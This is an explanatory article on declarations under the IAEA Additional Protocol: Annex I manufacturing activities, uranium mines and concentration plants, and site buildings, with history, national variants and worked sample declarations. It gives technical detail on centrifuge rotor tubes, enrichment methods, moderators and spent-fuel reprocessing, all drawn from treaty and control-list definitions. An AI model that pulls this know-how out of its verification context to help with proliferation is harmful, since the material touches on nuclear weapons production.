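# Declaring sensitive manufacturing, uranium mines and nuclear sites under the IAEA Additional Protocol

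## Why the IAEA asks about factories, mines and buildings

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states use nuclear material for peaceful purposes. Most of these checks, called safeguards, are based on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) and obliges every other member to accept IAEA inspection. For the first two decades of this system, inspectors mostly measured uranium and plutonium and compared the results with the state's records. Since 1997 states have been able to add a second agreement, the Additional Protocol, under which they also report on places that may hold no countable nuclear material, such as factories that make centrifuge parts, uranium mines, and the ordinary buildings around a reactor.

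### From ore to fuel and plutonium

Most uranium ore contains well under one per cent uranium. A concentration plant crushes the ore, leaches the uranium out with acid or alkali, and dries the product into a powder called yellowcake. A conversion plant then purifies the powder and, if the uranium will be enriched, turns it into uranium hexafluoride, a compound that becomes a gas when warmed.

Natural uranium is only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that fissions easily, and nearly all the rest is the heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas in a thin-walled cylinder (the rotor tube) so fast that the heavier molecules concentrate near the wall, leaving the gas nearer the axis very slightly richer in uranium-235. Because each machine enriches the gas so little, operators link hundreds or thousands. The same kind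 of machine can enrich uranium to the 3 to 5 per cent that most power reactors use or the roughly 90 per cent that weapon designers want.

Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Reactors that use heavy water or very pure graphite can run on natural uranium, so a state can make plutonium without enriching uranium. It must then separate the plutonium from the spent fuel. In the usual process, operators chop the fuel, dissolve it in nitric acid and separate the elements with a solvent. The fuel is so radioactive that they need hot cells, which are shielded chambers whose contents they handle by remote control.

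A non-nuclear-weapon state that is party to the NPT must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement. According to the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016), the state accepts safeguards on all source material (such as natural uranium and thorium) and all special fissionable material (such as plutonium and enriched uranium) in its peaceful activities. The IAEA has the right and the duty to ensure that safeguards apply to all of this material.

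Full accounting, however, begins only when uranium has reached a composition and purity suitable for making fuel or for enrichment, which in practice usually means at the conversion plant. Before that point, the state reports some exports and imports, but nobody keeps a running balance. For material past that point, the IAEA uses the "significant quantity" to help set the intensity of its inspections. This is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making one nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

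### Iraq, and the road to the model text

A state can account for all its declared nuclear material and still hide a weapons programme, as Iraq did. Iraq belonged to the NPT and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force. Inspectors regularly checked the declared reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, its nuclear centre near Baghdad, and found none missing. After the Gulf War of 1991, IAEA inspectors returned with far wider rights under a Security Council resolution and found a weapons programme that had made little use of the declared fuel. Iraq had recovered uranium from phosphate rock at Al Qaim, in the west, and purified it at an undeclared plant near Mosul. It had built electromagnetic separators, an old enrichment technology that uses a lot of electricity, at Tarmiya, and it was also working on centrifuges. Some of the secret research had taken place at Tuwaitha, near the buildings that inspectors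 had been visiting.

Part of this broke the agreement, which required Iraq to declare its purified uranium and everything it enriched. But much of it broke no reporting rule. Iraq did not have to declare what its workshops made or how much uranium concentrate it produced for itself. At the time, a state had to give the IAEA the design of a new plant only about six months before nuclear material was due to arrive there, so it could spend years building the plant without telling the agency.

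Mayhew (2022), in *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*, attributes the subsequent reforms largely to this discovery. In February 1993 the IAEA's Board of Governors, the body of member states that oversees its work, approved a voluntary scheme for reporting trade in nuclear material and equipment. In December 1993 the IAEA launched Programme 93+2, a wider effort to find and fill gaps in safeguards, named for its starting year and the two years allowed for it. The Director General presented the results to the Board in two parts in June 1995. Part 1 contained measures the IAEA could carry out under its existing legal powers, and the Board let the IAEA proceed with them. The secretariat recommended new legal authority for Part 2, which required negotiating with states.

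In June 1996 the Board set up a committee, known as Committee 24, to negotiate the text. Less than a year later, on 15 May 1997, the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol. The text's restraint may partly explain the speed. The preamble commits both sides to keep the frequency and intensity of the new activities to the minimum consistent with their aim, and Article 4 forbids the IAEA to verify the new declarations "mechanistically or systematically". When Colin Powell, then US Secretary of State, recommended the American protocol for ratification in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), he described the overall design as a balance between more effective safeguards and the states' interest in avoiding undue interference with legitimate work.

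### The three duties

Article 2 of the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1997) lists many things for states to declare, including research, equipment exports and ten-year plans. Three of the items concern physical places where work toward a weapon might leave early evidence.

| | Buildings | Manufacturing | Mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 2.a.(iii) | 2.a.(iv) | 2.a.(v) |
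| What the state declares | A general description of every building on every nuclear site, with its use, its contents if these are not apparent, and a map of the site | The scale of operations at each location engaged in one of the activities listed in Annex I | The location, operational status and estimated annual capacity of uranium mines and of uranium and thorium concentration plants, plus current annual production for the whole country |
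| When the IAEA may visit | Selectively, to assure itself that nothing undeclared is there | To resolve a question or an inconsistency | Selectively, to assure itself that nothing undeclared is there |

The requirements to declare factories, mines and buildings each cover something that went unreported in Iraq. A duty to describe every building on a site would have covered the buildings near the declared reactor at Tuwaitha, although the state itself draws the site boundary, within limits. The drafters of Annex I derived its fifteen manufacturing and construction activities from the known ways of obtaining nuclear material. These include making centrifuge rotor tubes and electromagnetic separators, as well as making nuclear-grade graphite and building hot cells, which are associated with the plutonium route. Al Qaim would have had to be declared as a concentration plant.

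The state provides only coarse information, such as a "general description" of a building or the "estimated" capacity of a mine. The model text explicitly exempts the mining entry from detailed nuclear material accountancy, and a state gives the output of an individual mine only if the IAEA asks for it. The declarations contain no opening or closing balances, so an inspector cannot use them to find that, say, eight kilograms of material are missing.

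A government that means to cheat will leave its secret workshop out of the declaration. But Powell told the President that broad declarations make the early stages of a weapons programme harder to hide, because they give the IAEA a reference base to compare with other information, including information from other states. For example, a supplier abroad might report shipping centrifuge equipment to a country whose declaration lists no centrifuge work. Before 1997 the report would have been only a curiosity, but under the Protocol it is an inconsistency that the state has to respond to. The argument is sound, but it depends on the IAEA getting that other information.

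The IAEA can follow up a declaration through complementary access, its right under the Protocol to visit places beyond those open to ordinary inspection. It must normally give at least 24 hours' notice, but this can be two hours or less when inspectors are already on a nuclear site for other work. At the state's request, the two sides arrange managed access, which protects secrets while still letting the inspectors do their job. Under the arrangement the United States negotiated, for example, staff may put away sensitive papers, drape cloth over equipment and log off computers.

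As the bottom row of the table shows, inspectors face more conditions when visiting a factory than a mine. They may choose to visit a declared mine, or any place on a nuclear site, without suspecting anything. To visit a rotor-tube factory outside a nuclear site, they need a question or an inconsistency to resolve, and they must normally give the state a chance to clear it up first. If the state then cannot provide access, it must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the IAEA by other means. The state does not have that alternative for a mine. This is surprising, because a rotor-tube factory would seem more revealing than a mine. The most likely reason is that manufacturers, many of them private firms with trade secrets and no nuclear material on the premises, would not have accepted inspectors on the same terms as reactor operators.

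### The timetable

A state sends its first declarations under all three articles within 180 days of its protocol entering into force. It then sends updates by 15 May each year, covering the previous calendar year. If nothing has changed, it has to report that too.

If a firm starts making rotor tubes in early January 2026, its country need not declare the work until the update due on 15 May 2027, more than sixteen months later. Exports of listed equipment must be reported sooner, within sixty days of the end of each quarter. The IAEA may well learn that one country has exported centrifuge parts before the importing country reports that anyone there has begun to use them.

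### Whom the Protocol binds

Each state signs its own protocol with the IAEA, the Board approves it, and the state then brings it into force. The model text is not binding by itself. A non-nuclear-weapon state can choose whether to sign, but the Board requires protocols to comprehensive agreements to contain every measure in the model.

A protocol can also remain out of force for years after a state signs it. The IAEA's status list, *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024), shows that Australia signed in September 1997 and had its protocol in force by December of that year. Algeria received the Board's approval in 2004 and signed in 2018, but its protocol was still not in force at the end of 2024.

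The IAEA (2025) counted 144 states with protocols in force on 30 June 2025, of which 138 also had comprehensive agreements. Its safeguards statement for 2025 also gives 138, out of 182 states with comprehensive agreements, according to the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad in *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*. The count for 2026 is less certain. In its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), delivered to the Board in June, the European Union congratulated Guinea and Somalia on bringing both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol into force this year, which would make 146 protocols. In a statement the same month, the Australian Embassy in Vienna welcomed a comprehensive agreement for each of them but did not mention protocols. Either count slightly overstates the system's reach, because many of these states have almost nothing nuclear to declare.

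A protocol in force also lets the IAEA draw a broader conclusion. For 2025, it found that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities in 75 of the 138 states. For the other 63, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether anything undeclared existed. It reached at most this narrower conclusion for the 32 states that Sada El-Balad lists as having a comprehensive agreement but no protocol.

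The six protocols that account for the difference between 138 and 144 belong to the five nuclear-weapon states and India. NTI (2021) notes that all six vary significantly from the model. The Board allowed for this from the beginning by asking the Director General to negotiate with nuclear-weapon states on whichever measures each of them identified as useful. The NPT does not require nuclear-weapon states to accept any such measures. Powell explained that the United States volunteered because many non-nuclear-weapon states pressed it to do so during the negotiations, and because it wanted to show that safeguards put no country at a commercial disadvantage.

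The British version, in force since 31 December 2020, appears in *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the United Kingdom* (2024), published by the FCDO, the foreign ministry. The United Kingdom declares Annex I manufacturing activities only "where these involve links with fuel cycle operations in a NNWS" (a non-nuclear-weapon state). It declares mines and concentration plants only if they produce for such a state, and it leaves out their estimated capacity. The British version also drops the duty to describe every building on a site. On this wording, a British workshop that makes rotor tubes for an enrichment plant in the Netherlands belongs in the declaration, but it would not if it supplied only a British plant. These limits make sense if the purpose is to catch undeclared work in other countries. The declarations don't give a full picture of the British industry and were not designed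 to do so.

The American protocol, in force since January 2009, is closer to the model on paper. It includes all three duties and requires no foreign link. But a national security exclusion narrows them. The United States may withhold any location or activity if declaring it would give the IAEA access to something of direct national security significance, and it alone decides when that is so. According to the analysis sent to the Senate with Powell's letter, the United States will have undeclared nuclear material and activities, some of them at places in its civil programme, and "the Agency knows and accepts that this will be the case". An undeclared enrichment workshop would be a grave matter in Japan or Brazil but may be lawful and expected in the United States, so an inspector can infer almost nothing from a gap in the American declaration.

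India, which never joined the NPT, conceded the least. Its draft protocol, included in the IAEA's *The Conclusion of Safeguards Agreements and of Additional Protocols* (2009), went to the Board in February 2009. The draft covers exports of listed nuclear equipment and of uranium and thorium not yet pure enough for fuel or enrichment. India did not agree to declare any factories, mines or buildings, and the draft does not provide for complementary access. At India's request, it also includes a clause to keep the protocol from hindering any work that India does for its own purposes outside its safeguards agreement.

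## Deciding which manufacturing to declare and stating its scale

Before declaring any of the fifteen activities in Annex I, a government has to find out who in the country carries them out and check each product against a technical definition. It then describes the scale of operations at each location by stating what the factory makes, roughly how much it could make, and how much it made.

### The physical model and Hooper's distinction

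The drafters derived Annex I from the physical model, the IAEA's technical description of every known step from uranium ore to weapons-usable material. According to the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004), staff developed the model under Part 1 of Programme 93+2, as part of a wider effort to analyse information about states. The drafters could look through the model for the equipment or material that would reveal each process.

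Richard Hooper, who then directed the IAEA's Division of Concepts and Planning, explained this approach to Committee 24 in March 1997. Mayhew quotes the record. Hooper said the aim had been to list all known processes for obtaining nuclear material and then to identify the signs that such a process exists. He divided the signs into "necessary and sufficient conditions" for a process that produces nuclear material and signs that were "only indicative" of one. A sign is necessary if nobody can run the process without it, and sufficient if finding it proves that the process exists. Hooper put beryllium metal among the indicative signs because a state could achieve the same effects without it. Beryllium was one of three materials that the committee considered and left off the list.

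Rotor tubes come close to passing his test. Every gas centrifuge needs one, and a tube designed for a centrifuge has no other obvious use. But a rotor-tube factory may export everything it makes, so it proves only that someone, in some country, enriches uranium or intends to. Very pure graphite falls much further short. A state can make plutonium using heavy water instead, and most of the graphite that meets the Annex I definition may go to ordinary industry. Hooper had counted such ordinary uses against boron-10, another of the three rejected materials. The finished list therefore contains items that his distinction, strictly applied, would have excluded. Mayhew's own description of the fifteen activities as chokepoints in the production of weapons-usable material fits them better.

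### Seven activities for enrichment

Item (i) covers making centrifuge rotor tubes and assembling gas centrifuges. In the IAEA's model text, a rotor tube has a wall no more than 12 millimetres thick and a diameter between 75 and 400 millimetres. It is made of a material that is very strong for its weight: maraging steel (an exceptionally strong alloy steel), a high-strength aluminium alloy, or a composite of strong fibres. The tube's wall moves at about 300 metres per second or more, which would tear a weaker tube apart.

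Item (ii) is the manufacture of diffusion barriers, the filters used in an older enrichment method. Operators pump uranium hexafluoride gas against a barrier with pores 10 to 100 nanometres wide, and slightly more of the lighter molecules get through. The definition covers the finished filter but not the special nickel, aluminium oxide and polymer powders used to make it. A state must still report exports of those powders.

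Three more items concern methods that work on uranium as a vapour or as charged particles. Laser-based systems (iii) use light tuned to excite uranium-235 but not uranium-238, so that a collector can pick out the excited atoms or molecules. An electromagnetic isotope separator (iv) sends a beam of uranium ions through a magnetic field, where the lighter ions follow a tighter curve. Uranium plasma generation systems (vii) produce the plasma for a method in which an electric field tuned to uranium-235 makes its ions spiral more widely until they strike a collector. For this method, Annex I covers only the equipment that generates the plasma, so a firm could make the microwave sources and excitation coils for the same plant without appearing in a declaration.

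Item (v), "columns or extraction equipment", refers to equipment for chemical enrichment. Because the uranium isotopes differ slightly in mass, they divide slightly differently between two liquids, or between a liquid and a resin. Repeating this over thousands of stages separates them. Item (vi) covers separation nozzles and vortex tubes, which send uranium hexafluoride, mixed with hydrogen or helium, around a tight curve so that the heavier molecules drift outward. The curved channel of a nozzle has a radius of less than one millimetre.

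Centrifuges now do nearly all the world's enrichment, so most governments will never have anything to declare under items (ii) to (vii). These items are still worth listing because a government with a secret programme may choose a method that no commercial operator would consider. Iraq, for example, built electromagnetic separators more than four decades after the United States had used them to enrich uranium for its first uranium bomb.

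### Four activities for reactors

Zirconium tubes (viii) hold the fuel in most power reactors. Zirconium absorbs very few neutrons, but the hafnium that naturally occurs with it absorbs many, so reactor-grade metal must contain less than one part of hafnium to 500 parts of zirconium by weight. The definition also has a threshold of 500 kilograms in any twelve months.

Heavy water (ix) and nuclear-grade graphite (x) are moderators, materials that slow neutrons so that they cause more fissions. Both absorb very few neutrons, so a reactor that uses either can run without enriched uranium.

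Heavy water contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. Annex I covers the manufacture or upgrading of any deuterium compound with more than one deuterium atom to 5,000 hydrogen atoms. Ordinary water has about one to 6,400, so a producer exceeds the Annex I ratio almost as soon as it begins to concentrate deuterium, long before the product is good enough for a reactor.

Graphite counts if its purity is better than 5 parts per million boron equivalent and its density is greater than 1.50 grams per cubic centimetre. Boron absorbs neutrons strongly, and the "boron equivalent" is the amount of boron that would absorb as many neutrons as all the impurities combined.

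Reactor control rods (xii) absorb neutrons to regulate the chain reaction or shut it down. The definition includes the structures that support or suspend the rods, if a supplier sells them separately. It excludes rods for "zero energy" reactors, which can produce no more than 100 grams of plutonium a year.

### Four activities for spent fuel

Flasks for irradiated fuel (xi) are heavy containers for transporting or storing spent fuel. They shield people from the fuel's radiation and carry away the heat it still produces. Chopping machines (xiv) are remotely operated shears or other cutters that open the fuel's metal casing so that acid can reach the fuel inside.

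Criticality-safe tanks and vessels (xiii) hold the dissolved fuel and the solutions that come from it. Too much plutonium solution in a wide tank can start a chain reaction, but in a narrow tank so many neutrons escape through the walls that the reaction dies out. Typical designs are cylinders no more than 175 millimetres across or flat tanks no more than 75 millimetres wide. Designers can also build a neutron absorber into the walls.

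Item (xv), the construction of hot cells, is the only one of the fifteen that concerns a structure. A hot cell, or a group of connected cells, counts if it has a total volume of at least 6 cubic metres, equipment for remote operation, and shielding equivalent to at least half a metre of concrete with a density of 3.2 grams per cubic centimetre. Ordinary concrete is less dense, so a wall of it would need to be about 70 centimetres thick to have the same mass.

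Annex I does not list the solvent extractors that separate plutonium from the rest of the fuel. They appear in Annex II, the longer list of equipment whose export a state must report. Despite its title, item (v) of Annex I, "columns or extraction equipment", does not cover them, because its definition includes only equipment for enrichment.

### From a product to a decision

An official who learns of a possible manufacturer can settle most cases in four steps.

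1. See whether the activity is one of the fifteen. Making reactor pressure vessels is not, although Annex II includes the vessels.
2. Compare the product with its definition. For eleven of the activities, the drafters defined the product by referring to an entry in Annex II. They wrote out definitions of heavy water, graphite, flasks and hot cells in Annex I itself.
3. Find out whether anybody made the product, or built the hot cell, during the period that the declaration covers.
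4. Establish where the work took place. Work inside the country needs an entry for each activity at each location, while work in another country needs none.

The comparison in step 2 often depends on intention as well as measurement. Many Annex II entries apply only to items "especially designed or prepared" for a nuclear use, a phrase that comes from the NPT. Mayhew explains that the drafters used it to limit the entries to items with a single, nuclear use. For example, a carbon-fibre tube 200 millimetres across with 3-millimetre walls matches every figure in the definition of a rotor tube if the fibre is strong enough. A firm that makes such tubes has to report them if it designed them for centrifuges, but not if it designed them as rollers for printing presses. An official who has only the drawings may be unable to tell which use the firm intended.

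The graphite definition has no such condition. A state must declare anyone who makes graphite of the stated purity and density, whoever buys it and whatever it is for. But the state reports a graphite export only if the graphite is for a reactor and shipments to one country exceed 30 tonnes in twelve months, and that state's government decides whether the use is nuclear. Heavy water exports have two similar conditions, with a threshold of 200 kilograms of deuterium. A graphite maker can therefore export its whole output for non-nuclear use without any export report, and the manufacturing declaration may be the only way its government tells the IAEA about the factory.

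For step 3, the IAEA advises states preparing their first declaration to count any activity that existed at any point during the period, even if it had stopped by the end. Goods for export count in full. A factory that could have made a listed product but made none does not count. For example, a workshop with all the tools to make rotor tubes is not declared for a year in which it makes none, but would be if it finished even one. This spares governments from guessing what every precision-engineering firm could make, but it also means that the declarations record production and show capacity only incidentally.

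The IAEA also tells states that they need not declare the manufacture of parts for hot cells, such as shielded windows and remote manipulators. They also need not declare manufacturing that another country does for them, because that country will generally report the export. But if that country has no protocol in force, the product could arrive without an export report from the country that made it or a manufacturing entry from the state that ordered it.

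A government has to know who its manufacturers are before it can declare their work, but many of the relevant firms have no nuclear licence, and some may never have heard of the Protocol. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Provision of Information* (2016) describes how several unnamed states found them. One safeguards authority obtained a list of past exporters from the export-control office and asked the nuclear industry to name its suppliers of Annex I items. Another searched open sources, consulted customs, and identified makers of centrifuge components, hot-cell components and spent-fuel flasks. Its search went beyond what must be declared, since it included hot-cell windows and manipulators. A third sent firms a questionnaire about their capabilities, adapted from another state's. Asking about capability is sensible at this stage, even though idle capability is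 not declared, because the government learns which firms to ask again next year.

### Which centrifuge parts count

Annex II separately lists the many specially made parts of a gas centrifuge under entries 5.1.1 (rotating parts) and 5.1.2 (non-rotating parts). Annex I refers to only one of these parts, entry 5.1.1(b).

| Part | What it does | Annex II entry | Does a state declare its manufacture? |
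|---|---|---|---|
| Rotor tube | Holds the spinning gas | 5.1.1(b) | Yes |
| Complete rotor assembly | Combines one or more tubes with their internal and end fittings | 5.1.1(a) | Not as such, though making the tubes counts |
| Rings and bellows | Support a tube or join several tubes together | 5.1.1(c) | No |
| Baffles | Divide the space inside the tube and help the gas circulate | 5.1.1(d) | No |
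| Top and bottom caps | Close the ends of the tube and connect it to the bearings and motor | 5.1.1(e) | No |
| Bearings, dampers, molecular pumps, motor stators, housings and scoops | Support, drive and enclose the rotor, and draw off the gas | 5.1.2 | No |

A firm could thus supply bellows, caps and bearings for a thousand machines at home without an entry in the manufacturing declaration. If it shipped the same parts abroad, its government would have to report the export. Whoever put the thousand machines together at home would need an entry, because the assembly of centrifuges counts wherever the parts come from. In a country that declares honestly, then, the IAEA should learn of the machines, though it may not learn who made most of the pieces. (Iran's workshops later gave the distinction practical importance.)

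The static parts were plausibly omitted because, according to a note in Annex II, they are neither difficult to make nor dependent on unique materials. But according to the same note, a centrifuge plant needs them in large numbers, so the quantity can itself be an important indication of their use. That would have been an argument for including them. Among the rotating parts, bellows and end caps require the same high-strength materials as the tube, and the technical definitions give no obvious reason to treat them differently.

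It is unclear whether a firm must declare its work if it buys finished tubes, joins them with bellows, fits the baffles and caps, and sells the complete rotors. On a literal reading of Annex I, it has nothing to declare, because it has not made the tubes or assembled a whole centrifuge, which also needs a vacuum enclosure and a stationary set of tubes for feeding and extracting the gas. Governments that are unsure can ask the IAEA informally, and it would make sense to do so here.

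### Writing an entry

The IAEA's guidelines include a standard table for the declaration. The guidelines are advice, and only the protocol binds a state, but with minor exceptions every state that submitted declarations before 2004 followed them. The IAEA first issued guidelines in August 1997 and produced the 2004 edition after collecting problems and suggestions from states and its own staff. The 2004 edition still appears to be current, since the IAEA's practice guide referred readers to it for details in 2016 and the agency offers it on its publications page.

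The way states send declarations has changed more than what the declarations contain. In 2004 the IAEA still accepted paper, although it strongly urged states to send electronic files to reduce transcription errors by its staff. The IAEA supplies software called Protocol Reporter, and according to *Protocol Reporter Update* (2014) it released version 1.0 in 1999 and version 2.0 in December 2008. By 2016 it was recommending version 3. States can now submit declarations through the IAEA's State Declarations Portal, which has end-to-end encryption and two-factor authentication.

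Each row of the table covers one activity at one location. The state gives the roman numeral of the Annex I item, the name of the organisation and the address where the work happens, not the address of a parent company's head office. The IAEA needs the work address to see where the factory is in relation to other declared places and to name the right location if it asks for access. If the address is imprecise, the state adds geographic coordinates.

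In the column for the scale of operations, the state describes the activity and its products well enough for the IAEA to see how they relate to the country's nuclear programme, after allowing for exports. It also indicates the scale, giving either the approximate capacity and the share of it in use or the amount produced during the period. The amount produced doesn't show capacity, so "twenty rotor tubes" might describe a small workshop at full capacity or a large factory that is nearly idle.

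The state may also use this column to notify the IAEA that managed access will apply to part of the premises. This notice is optional, and the state can leave the details until inspectors ask to visit. The IAEA prefers early notice, presumably because inspectors who expect covered machinery are less likely to object to it when they arrive.

Each declaration and each entry within it has a number, so "3-21" means entry 21 of declaration 3. If a factory stands on a nuclear site, the state puts the reference for the factory's building beside the manufacturing entry and adds the site or facility code to the address. Readers can then match the factory's output to the description of its building.

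### Ruritania's factories

The IAEA filled in sample declarations for a fictional state, Ruritania, to show the expected level of detail. The first manufacturing declaration describes the situation as of 1 October 2001, and an update covers the rest of the year.

| Product and Annex I item | Capacity or size | Activity declared | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotor tubes and centrifuges (i) | About 200 a year | 20 made | A pilot enrichment plant in Ruritania |
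| Heavy water (ix), first declaration | About 200 tonnes a year | About 50% of capacity in service | Almost all nuclear |
| Heavy water (ix), update | About 300 tonnes a year | About 70% of capacity in service | Almost all nuclear, at home and for an export stock |
| Graphite (x) | About 1,000 tonnes a year | About 60% of capacity | All but about 10 tonnes non-nuclear |
| Beryllium and bismuth (voluntary) | Not given | Several kilograms of beryllium, several tens of kilograms of bismuth | Not given |
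| Hot cells (xv), update | Ten connected cells, about 32 cubic metres | Under construction | Isotopes for industry and medicine |

The centrifuge manufacturer, Rotating Machines Inc., works in Building RA-18 on the site of a nuclear research centre. Its manufacturing entry, 5-1, refers to entry 3-21, which describes RA-18 as a one-storey enrichment development centre of 1,070 square metres. Entry 3-21 refers back to 5-1, and both entries mention managed access.

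Two of the figures are ambiguous. The IAEA wrote that the capacity was "approximately 200 rotor tubes and assembled centrifuges per year", which most naturally means 200 of each but could mean 200 altogether. The entry also gives 20 as the number "manufactured during the period", but the declaration describes a single date, 1 October, and does not say when the period began. Twenty machines would be a tenth of capacity if the period was a year, but more than the workshop's normal maximum if it was a month. A real government could make this clear by giving the dates of the period.

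The heavy water entries are easier to use. Production more than doubled, from about 100 tonnes a year (half of the 200-tonne capacity) to about 210 tonnes (70 per cent of 300). The capacity figures alone would have shown a rise of only 50 per cent. Ruritania also volunteers a reason for the increase, which is that the plant is now building up a stock for export. The IAEA can follow this up, because exports of heavy water for reactors should eventually appear in Ruritania's export reports if they are large enough.

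Specialty Metals Co. makes graphite at a rate of about 600 tonnes a year, of which only about 10 tonnes, less than 2 per cent, go to nuclear customers. If Annex I covered only graphite for reactor use, Ruritania's declaration would omit the rest and would not show that the country could supply a reactor from its ordinary industrial production.

The same company makes beryllium and very pure bismuth. Neither is an Annex I item, so Ruritania leaves the item column blank and marks the entry as voluntary. The IAEA included this entry as an example for states that wish to report such materials, and it mentions tritium and boron-10 as other candidates. A voluntary entry creates no new kind of obligation, but it can save the state and the IAEA a later inquiry if the IAEA learns of the material from another source.

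The hot cells show why the definition refers to the total volume of connected cells. General Radioisotopes Ltd. is building ten, with an average volume of 3.2 cubic metres. One cell of that size would fall short of the required 6 cubic metres, but together the ten have more than five times that volume. The company's medical and industrial purpose makes no difference, because a chemist could use the same shielding and manipulators to handle spent fuel.

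This example contains a mistake. Construction began in July 2001, so the project was already under way on 1 October and belonged in the first declaration, but it appears only in the update dated 2 May 2002. A state may send corrections at any time, so a real government that discovered the omission in November would not have to wait for the update.

### Updates and the last entry

In an annual update, a state includes only new or changed entries. It writes out each changed entry in full and adds a reference to the old one, as Ruritania does when its revised heavy water entry refers to entry 5-2. If nothing has changed under the article, the state writes "No Change" at the top. If it never had any such manufacturing, it writes "Nothing to Declare".

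The IAEA assumes that any entry missing from an update is still valid. This works well for an address or a production capacity, which can stay the same for years, but badly for a count. Ruritania's update does not mention rotor tubes, so the entry with 20 tubes stands. It is unclear whether Rotating Machines made another 20 in the last three months of 2001, continued at about the same rate, or made so few that an official saw no reason to report them. A government could avoid this ambiguity by restating the number each year.

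When a factory stops making a listed product, the state reports this in one last entry. It then has no duty to report the factory again unless production resumes, even if the idle machines are still in the building. For hot cells, the last entry comes when construction ends, which is also when the cells become usable. Cells on a nuclear site will continue to appear in the description of its buildings. A cell elsewhere that handles no nuclear material, such as one for medical isotopes, may drop out of the annual declarations when its owner starts using it.

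### The American form

The United States collects the same information from companies on standard forms. According to *Supporting Statement 0694-0135*, the Commerce Department published the underlying regulations on 31 October 2008, and its Bureau of Industry and Security developed the forms. The department's *Report Handbook for Locations* includes Form AP-5, "Nuclear-Related Manufacturing, Assembly or Construction Activities", for factories outside the US nuclear sites that the IAEA has selected for safeguards. Factories on those sites use Form AP-F, which has the same title.

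The *Report Handbook for Sites of IAEA-Selected Facilities* contains form AP-F and its instructions. The company enters one of fifteen activity codes, which follow the order of Annex I, and ticks a box to show whether the activity is new, changed, unchanged or finished. The "Ceased Activity" box, for finished activities, replaces the last entry in the IAEA's format. The company also identifies the building and, if necessary, the rooms, and gives its approximate production for the past calendar year in items or kilograms.

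Under the instructions, a company reports figures below ten exactly, rounds those between 10 and 1,000 to the nearest ten, and rounds larger ones to two significant figures. An output of 27 rotor tubes becomes 30, and 1,525 becomes 1,500. The rounding will rarely matter to an analyst estimating a factory's scale.

The lack of a box for capacity matters more. Rotating Machines would report 20 items on AP-F, and the form would not show that it could make 200. There is no box for the customer or the purpose either, so Specialty Metals would report some 600,000 kilograms of graphite for a full year without showing that almost all of it went to ordinary industry. A company can add these details on a continuation sheet, but the instructions for AP-F do not require it to. The IAEA's guidelines allow a state to report production alone, so leaving out capacity is within the rules. Leaving out the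 purpose may not be, because the guidelines call for enough description to connect the product with the country's nuclear programme. The handbook's form for uranium and thorium concentration plants has spaces for both capacity and production, so capacity was hardly left off AP-F because nobody realised a form could include it.

AP-F has the same problem with unchanged entries as the IAEA format. A company that ticks "Activity with no changes" need not complete the rest, including the production figure. Strictly, a company may tick the box only if its output is the same as before, but a compliance officer could easily think it applies whenever the company still makes the same product in the same place.

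Companies must send their annual reports to the Bureau by 31 January, which leaves officials three and a half months to compile the national declaration before the IAEA's deadline of 15 May. The American forms take little time to complete. By the handbook's estimate, about 129 respondents spend a total of 844 hours a year on them, or roughly six and a half hours each.

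## Declaring uranium mines and concentration plants

Every way of making a nuclear weapon starts with ore. A state that plans to build one secretly needs uranium that the IAEA isn't already counting, and if it has its own mine, it doesn't have to buy from a foreign seller who might report the sale. A mine's output is not yet under full accounting, so the mine declaration may be the only regular figure the IAEA receives for a country's uranium production. The IAEA says in its guidelines that the declaration is meant to complete its knowledge of all the nuclear material a state holds, including the capacity to produce more.

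### Where full accounting begins

Paragraph 34 of the standard comprehensive safeguards agreement sorts uranium and thorium by purity. Under 34(c), full accounting starts when material pure enough for fuel or enrichment leaves the plant or processing step that made it, or is imported. From then on, the state reports every inventory change. Ordinary yellowcake falls below the 34(c) purity threshold and counts as impure source material because it contains impurities that would spoil fuel or damage enrichment equipment.

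A concentration plant that refines its product far enough comes under full safeguards itself, even if it stands beside the mine. In its practice guide, the IAEA advises governments that are unsure whether a product is refined enough to consult it or invite its staff for a technical visit. Inspectors can also determine this during complementary access to the mine. Exporters and importers sometimes classify the same shipment differently. If the exporter reports it as impure but the importer enters it in its accounts as natural uranium, the IAEA finds a receipt with no matching shipment.

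For impure material, the agreement requires a state to report only exports and imports. Under paragraph 34(a), the state reports the quantity, composition and destination of exports to non-nuclear-weapon states, unless the material is for a specifically non-nuclear purpose such as colouring ceramics. Paragraph 34(b) sets a similar rule for imports. An annual summary is enough, although the IAEA prefers monthly or quarterly figures. A state that mined uranium and kept it, as Iraq did, did not have to report it under these rules.

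The Protocol adds a duty to report stocks, as well as trade for non-nuclear purposes. The table combines the rules in the agreement with those in Article 2.a.(vi) of the IAEA's model text.

| What happens to the impure uranium | What the state must report | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| It stays in the country | Quantity, composition and use at each location with more than 10 tonnes | Protocol, 2.a.(vi)(a) |
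| It goes to a non-nuclear-weapon state for nuclear use | Quantity, composition and destination | Agreement, 34(a) |
| It goes to a nuclear-weapon state for nuclear use | Nothing, though many states report it voluntarily | None |
| It goes abroad for non-nuclear use | Quantity, composition and destination, if exports to that country exceed 10 tonnes in the year | Protocol, 2.a.(vi)(b) |
| It arrives for nuclear use | Quantity and composition | Agreement, 34(b) |
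| It arrives for non-nuclear use | Quantity, composition, location and use, if the year's imports exceed 10 tonnes | Protocol, 2.a.(vi)(c) |

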